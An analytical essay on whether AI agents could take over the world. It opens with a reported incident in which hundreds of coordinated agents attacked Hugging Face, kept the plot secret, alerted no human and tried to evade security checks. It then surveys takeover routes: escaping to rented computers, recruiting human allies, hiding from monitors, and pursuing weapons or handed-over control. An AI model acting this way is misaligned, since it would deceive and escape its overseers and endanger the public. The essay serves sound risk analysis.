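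The agents also made ordinary mistakes when working together. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another impersonated a colleague by accident. Several set off false alarms and apologized.

The agents were much better than people at keeping a secret. If each of 700 people in a plot had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it would be less than one in a thousand. Yet in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it. Unlike the people in this calculation, copies of an AI do not decide independently. That could also help developers, because if they trained one copy to report such behaviour reliably, the others would probably report it too.

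A few agents showed signs of restraint. One refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. Another asked the group whether it should email a real researcher for access to some data. A third objected that this would mean manipulating someone outside the test, and the agent that had asked dropped the idea.

### How people discovered and stopped the agents

OpenAI had already dealt with an earlier version of the problem, after agents caused an outage in one of its internal systems at the beginning of July. OpenAI paused some tests while it investigated, and on 6 July it replaced the system, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted the tests the next day, and by the evening of 8 July new agents had set up the board they used for the attack.

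The attack faded in two stages. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and by then all 11 of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect some outside process shut the agents down. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest. Some of those agents noticed they had lost access, but they mostly waited or told the others.

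In both incidents, people took far longer to notice the agents than to stop them. AISI took three days to notice them and an hour to shut everything down. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that OpenAI agents had started another message board in May, on an obscure German wiki. Outside researchers found it months later, when it had about 18,000 messages.

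People also had trouble working out afterwards what had happened. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far too many transcripts to read, so they relied on AI for much of the analysis, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have. If it did mislead them, even the finding that no agent alerted a human could be wrong.

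Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". People who share her concern can point out that these agents were not superintelligent, and that a more capable group might have realized the second check didn't exist or tried harder to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often tried to get past automatic security checks but rarely seemed to think about human investigators.

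Skeptics can reply that most of the people involved were not on guard. AISI had no system for watching its agents as they worked, and OpenAI restarted its tests within days of the earlier trouble. Both have since promised closer monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI also plans to isolate its agents better and respond to alerts faster, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

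Both replies are reasonable, and they make it hard to predict how a more capable group would do against people who expected it. Better planning could have delayed discovery, perhaps by a long time. But the agents depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. However intelligent they were, they could have kept going after a shutdown only if they had already found other computers to run on.

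## Whether a superintelligence could take over the world

To take over the world, an AI system would first have to find computers that nobody could switch off. It would also need money and materials, people or robots to do physical work, and a way to overcome anyone who resisted. It would then have to keep power stations and chip factories running, because its computers would fail without electricity and spare parts.

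Writers who think a takeover is possible make three arguments. In the invention argument, one superintelligence develops a technology that nobody can resist. In the numbers argument, hundreds of millions of AI systems win because there are so many, even though they are no cleverer than people. In the handover argument, people give AI so much of their work, money and authority that they can't get control back.

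The invention argument depends most on the marginal claim, that extra intelligence alone brings one agent much more power, because the system in that argument starts with little besides its intelligence. The numbers argument doesn't require superior intelligence, and the handover argument requires only that AI be good enough for people to rely on.

### A technology nobody can resist

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the invention argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, an AI becomes better than its makers at designing AI and improves itself until it is far more intelligent than anyone. It prepares in secret, behaves well while people can still stop it, and acts openly only when they no longer can. By then it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for it to dominate the world.

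In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarizes the abilities Bostrom has in mind for a superintelligent AI. It could break into computers worldwide, manipulate people, quickly make a fortune, and avoid any move that people might detect and stop. It could also design weapons that are cheap and quick to build but strong enough to overpower armies. Bostrom is especially interested in machines that could assemble almost anything from molecules. These would supply the labour and factories that an AI otherwise lacks.

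The AI would still need labour and a laboratory to make the first of these machines. Yudkowsky suggests that it could order proteins online and get somebody to mix them, which would deal with the labour because the people involved wouldn't have to know what they were making. But the designs would have to work with little or no testing, and protein designers are still a long way from that. This seems to be the weakest step in the invention argument.

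In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that a superintelligence would win even though nobody can say exactly how. Yudkowsky has long compared this to chess, where a beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can safely predict who will win. That prediction assumes both players start with the same pieces. The chess engine Leela plays far better than any human, yet a good master with a few minutes to think can beat it if it starts without its queen. To predict who would win a struggle for the world, we also need to know what each side starts with.

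Yudkowsky and Soares tell an illustrative story in which an AI escapes from its developer, obtains money and computers, and works through people. The AI secretly causes a pandemic. Afterwards, robots fill gaps in the workforce, and people give the AI more computing power because they need the treatments it discovers. People supply most of what this AI lacks, so the story is closer to the handover argument than to Bostrom's scenario.

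Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), David Thorstad argues that the case for such rapid self-improvement, including Bostrom's version, rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Even if an AI did improve that quickly, it might not take over quickly. Bostrom uses "fast takeoff" for a rise to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, but after such a rise an AI could still have to wait years for a factory to be built.

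### Hundreds of millions of ordinary copies

Karnofsky thinks AI could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. He estimates how many copies of an AI could run at once, drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra about the computing needed for an AI that could do anything a person can do remotely. He assumes that developing this AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time for one copy. The computing used to develop the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year.

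The number of copies of the AI would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and be more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could find ways to run more copies on each one.

The result depends heavily on the cost of running a copy, and recent experience suggests that capable agents are expensive. OpenAI's agents worked for at most 880,000 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem and used millions of dollars of computing. Even if the total was only $2 million, each hour cost about $2.30. At that price, running 300 million agents around the clock would cost $6 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of what the American economy produces. But computing gets cheaper, and agents that earned more than they cost could pay for their own expansion.

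To survive, the copies would want what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories without people shutting them down. They could get human allies to buy the property by paying them, threatening them, or promising to treat them well after winning. The property would officially belong to those people, so the authorities might not notice anything odd. The copies might also secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do its work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

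Karnofsky doesn't think people could prevent an AI takeover just by limiting how many copies they run. The computers that could run more copies would still exist, a situation Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI that escaped could rent those computers, earn money and make more copies of itself.

A common objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single system could defeat the rest. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the AI systems coordinated against people. The attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can work together, but most of them were copies of one model and all had the same goal. There is much less evidence that systems from rival companies would cooperate, and people could use some of them to watch the others.

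### Control that people give away

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. AI systems may help run companies and operate vehicles, robots and military drones. If these systems had hostile aims, he expects they would mostly behave until they had a good chance of winning together, much as rebels avoid hopeless attacks on a government.

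People could also lose control without any AI having a secret plan. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, ordinary people would have much less bargaining power.

Giving work to AI becomes a takeover only when people want control back and AI systems stop them. The case is less clear when people could switch the systems off, but only with terrible consequences. For example, an electricity company that had dismissed everyone who knew how to run the grid by hand would hesitate to turn off its AI, whatever the AI was doing.

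Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who runs Understanding AI, rejects the idea that greater intelligence automatically leads to world domination. But he finds it "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He would rather keep AI away from weapons and essential infrastructure than try to stop anyone from creating a hostile AI.

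The table shows what an AI would need at each step besides thinking, and who or what might supply it.

| Step | What it needs | Invention argument | Numbers argument | Handover argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | Computers that people can't or won't switch off | Its developer, then rented or hacked computers | Companies that run the copies, then human allies | Organizations that can't manage without AI |
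| Obtain resources | Money, energy and materials | Trading, theft or paid work | Customers who pay for the copies' work | Employers, investors and governments |
| Obtain hands | Workers, laboratories or robots | Laboratories that don't know the purpose | Hired people and robots | Staff who already take instructions from AI |
| Prevail over resistance | Weapons, or opponents who can't respond | A new technology | Many hackers, new weapons and human allies | Weapons that AI already operates |
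| Keep power and chips coming | Engineers, mines, transport and spare parts | Machines that build other machines | People at first, robots later | The existing workforce |

### Whether capability brings power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to concentrate on intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they attribute human power to better knowledge and tools rather than to biology. They think a capable AI likewise has little power unless it also gets the means to act. They expect AI's capabilities to increase indefinitely and want to stop capable systems from gaining power, whereas people who fear superintelligence usually concentrate on giving powerful systems safe goals.

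They think this would work because companies can limit each AI system to the tools and data its task requires, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. They also expect companies to want such controls because unreliable AI is bad for business. Among self-driving car developers, for example, Waymo was the most careful and has done best. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

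They also expect AI to spread slowly, which would give people time to add these controls. Electric power brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings and how people worked. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because it was too dangerous to train unreliable ones freely on the roads.

Finally, they argue that people will have AI too. They doubt that AI alone will do much better than people who use AI, except in a few areas such as chess. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters don't refute the prediction about persuasion, because the participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

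Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability isn't power, and anyone who predicts a takeover should explain where the AI would get the means to act. But their argument about people who use AI holds only if those people can trust the AI they use. In Karnofsky's scenario, the systems that people turn to for help are part of the threat. A general whose communications, plans and drones all depended on copies of a hostile AI would be worse off than one who had never used it. So the disagreement is largely about whether people would still have enough trustworthy AI to defend against the rest.

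Their evidence about slow adoption has two gaps. First, the essay omits military AI because much of it is secret and it raises separate problems, but control of weapons would matter a great deal in a takeover. Second, the boldest organizations may matter more than typical ones. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X after an update. Its developer, xAI, soon had it running again, and within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million.

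Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that making a person approve every decision seldom works, because either the person approves everything without much thought or a competitor with fewer safeguards wins. The same competition could weaken the other controls they recommend, which gives the handover argument some support.

### Permits, workers and repairs

In a reply to readers of Understanding AI, Lee argues that an AI with a trillion dollars and the mental abilities of a million workers couldn't simply start building killer robots. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory was for. Skilled workers would realize what they were making, and some would tell the government.

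A remote island wouldn't solve the problem. The AI's helpers would first have to build a port and an airport, which might take years, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make plenty of small arms, but Lee thinks a global war would also require heavy equipment.

Weapons take a long time to produce even when a rich government wants them. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Governments could also cut off an AI's money by freezing bank accounts and blockading territory.

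These are strong objections to building an army from nothing, but an AI could avoid many of them by using what already exists. One reader told Lee that anyone can earn money at a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they never visit. Another pointed out that warehouse workers already follow a computer's packing instructions, and drivers follow directions from a map application. None of these people would have to be loyal to an AI or even know it was involved. Lee answered that he couldn't see how traffic jams and swarms of small drones would lead to taking over the world. He has a point, because causing disruption is much easier than gaining control.

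Lee also argues that AI needs people to keep it running. Few if any robots can repair overhead power lines, mend underground cables or replace failing servers. Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* distinguishes more generally between work that only involves processing information and work that requires someone to be physically present. The two are complements, so a million brilliant electrical engineers working remotely still need someone to climb the pylon.

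But an AI's need for human maintenance workers protects people from extinction much better than from a takeover. During the Second World War, people in occupied countries kept their power stations and railways running under German control, partly because they needed electricity and food themselves. An AI that had taken over could also leave engineers in their jobs. The engineers could threaten to stop work, but shutting down the grid would also cut off their own water supplies and hospitals.

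One of Lee's readers suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity so that computers would always need people. The reader thought inspectors could spot such robots more easily than a hidden internet connection. But the ban would give up many of the economic benefits of robots, and any country that ignored it would gain an advantage.

### How fast robots and factories could multiply

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that growth rate, it would take 62 years to reach a billion, still less than a third of the number of human workers. Most of these robots are fixed arms that do a narrow range of tasks. Humanoid robots could eventually do a wider range of work, but by one estimate, companies shipped only about 13,000 in 2025.

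Industry can grow much faster when a government makes it a priority. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, so production doubled every year on average. If annual production of humanoid robots also doubled every year from 2025, it would pass 100 million in 2038, slightly more than the number of motor vehicles the world now makes each year. Robots that could build and run robot factories might multiply even faster, since each new one would add to the workforce. Nobody has yet built a factory that can reproduce itself.

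An AI system without human help would probably find chip production one of the hardest things to keep going. In 2024 xAI turned an existing factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to large-scale production, even with strong support from the US government. That factory also depends on suppliers all over the world, and only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. The AI system wouldn't have to make new chips immediately, because data-centre chips usually last several years.

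Chips might improve faster once AI does the research. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman notes that the workforce behind chip progress grew 18-fold while the computing a dollar buys grew a millionfold, enough to run a million times as many AI researchers for the same money. But a new chip still spends about three months in the factory, and researchers may need to see how it performs before they can improve the design.

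The American aircraft factories and the Memphis data centre also had the support of their owners and the authorities. An AI trying to build robots in secret would lack most of that support, so robot numbers are more likely to grow quickly if people want the robots.

### Which steps need new experiments

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, examines how suddenly a superintelligence could take over. His paper, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), lists six conditions for a sudden catastrophe. A superintelligence must exist. The knowledge it needs must already be available, or it must be able to acquire that knowledge quickly. It must then quickly turn the knowledge into control over something dangerous. It must have enough knowledge and enough control to cause a catastrophe, and it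 must choose to do so. By "quickly" Luuk means minutes to a couple of weeks.

Whether an AI could meet these conditions depends on the route it takes. If a dangerous system already exists and only a narrow authorization step prevents its use, an AI that got past this step would need no new science. If everything the AI needs to learn and control is digital, it can test ideas at computer speed. But if it has to invent a new physical technology, it must usually wait for experiments, which Luuk expects to take months or years. This delay is a serious problem for a version of the invention argument in which the AI takes over suddenly, but it matters much less to the handover argument.

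Luuk also built a simulation in which an agent chooses ideas to test. A fraction *r* of the ideas are useful. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, the agent goes straight to a useful idea, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing a useful idea is therefore

β + (1 − β) × r

If one idea in ten is useful, an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time and a superintelligent one with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time, so the superintelligent agent progresses 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas get rarer, this advantage rises towards 0.9/0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it. The largest advantage in Luuk's simulations of these two agents was 8.9. In a simulated physical world where each test took 100 times as long as in a simulated digital world, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital world.

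We can learn little about real superintelligence from the limit of 9, because it depends on the value of β Luuk gave the ordinary agent. Against a much weaker agent, with β = 0.0009, the limit is 1,000, and in his simulations the superintelligent agent was up to 82 times as fast. He also assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test, but researchers found a one-hour replacement for the four-week test of smallpox vaccine. Luuk says the simulation illustrates his assumptions and isn't an empirical model of real AI systems.

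He then added checkpoints where the agent had to wait for authorization. In the digital simulation, these cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that checkpoints slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, but this is true only relative to the time they would otherwise take. If one agent needs 10 days for a task, another needs 100, and both must also wait 30 days, the faster one's advantage falls from 10 times to 3.25 times, but it still finishes 90 days earlier. To prevent a takeover, the people at the checkpoint would have to recognize a dangerous request and refuse it.

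Luuk recommends that critical actions require several people's approval or a physical key, so that an AI can't complete them through software alone. One objection is that every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find. He replies that the superintelligence would also need access to the flaw and enough time to use it before defenders reacted, and that both depend on how people have built the system. This is reasonable, but he admits that companies have commercial reasons to give AI broad access and remove steps that slow it down.

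### Extinction would be harder than a takeover

In 2025 the American research organization RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and spread out. They tested this by considering nuclear war, engineered diseases and changes to the climate.

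The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead. Diseases could in principle cause extinction, but even one that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would therefore have to reach even communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary greenhouse warming wouldn't kill everyone, though industry could produce much more powerful gases that might. Causing extinction in any of these ways would be immensely difficult and couldn't happen by accident.

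Vermeer says that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, gain control of the necessary physical systems, both persuade people to help and hide what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without people. His team thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

A takeover requires less than extinction does. An AI could rule through people who kept its machines running, and it wouldn't have to find everyone living in remote places, because people there don't control armies, ports or data centres. Human numbers and adaptability, which reassured the RAND team about extinction, are therefore much less reassuring about a takeover.

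The reply *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI already in control wouldn't need to hurry, since it might have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would have to kill everybody at once. But it assumes the hardest parts of a takeover, which are gaining control and keeping it. An AI that still depended on human engineers would also have a strong reason to keep them alive.

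### What a delay is worth

If a takeover required factories, experiments or millions of robots, it would probably take years. A slow takeover is safer only if someone notices it and stops it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that people discover the plan and act effectively. A takeover that needs three months then has an 86% chance of succeeding before people stop it, while one that needs five years has only a 5% chance. If the monthly chance of being stopped is 0.5%, the five-year plan has a 74% chance of success.

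Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would respond in time. He compares a takeover to a civil war or revolution, where people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they think they can win. The signs might also be ambiguous, because an AI that made money, rented computers and hired staff would look much like a successful company.

People may also notice a problem and fail to stop it. OpenAI restarted its tests within days of the outage in July 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Governments tend to move more slowly. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI could require decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them. So a three-year delay might be too short for a new law, but it would give a company plenty of time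 to separate its most important systems from the internet.

Delay could also help the AI. Every year, companies build more data centres and robots and give AI more responsibility, so an AI that has no robots to control today might control millions later without doing anything suspicious. People would benefit from the extra time if they used it to improve monitoring, keep staff who can run essential services without AI, and require human control of weapons. Installing more robots without taking such precautions would give the AI the physical capacity it lacked.

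Waiting would be risky for the AI too. Developers regularly replace their models, and a new model might have different aims. Developers might also get better at detecting hidden plans. An AI that waited ten years for better robots might never get to use them, unless it had already gained access to computers that its developer didn't control.
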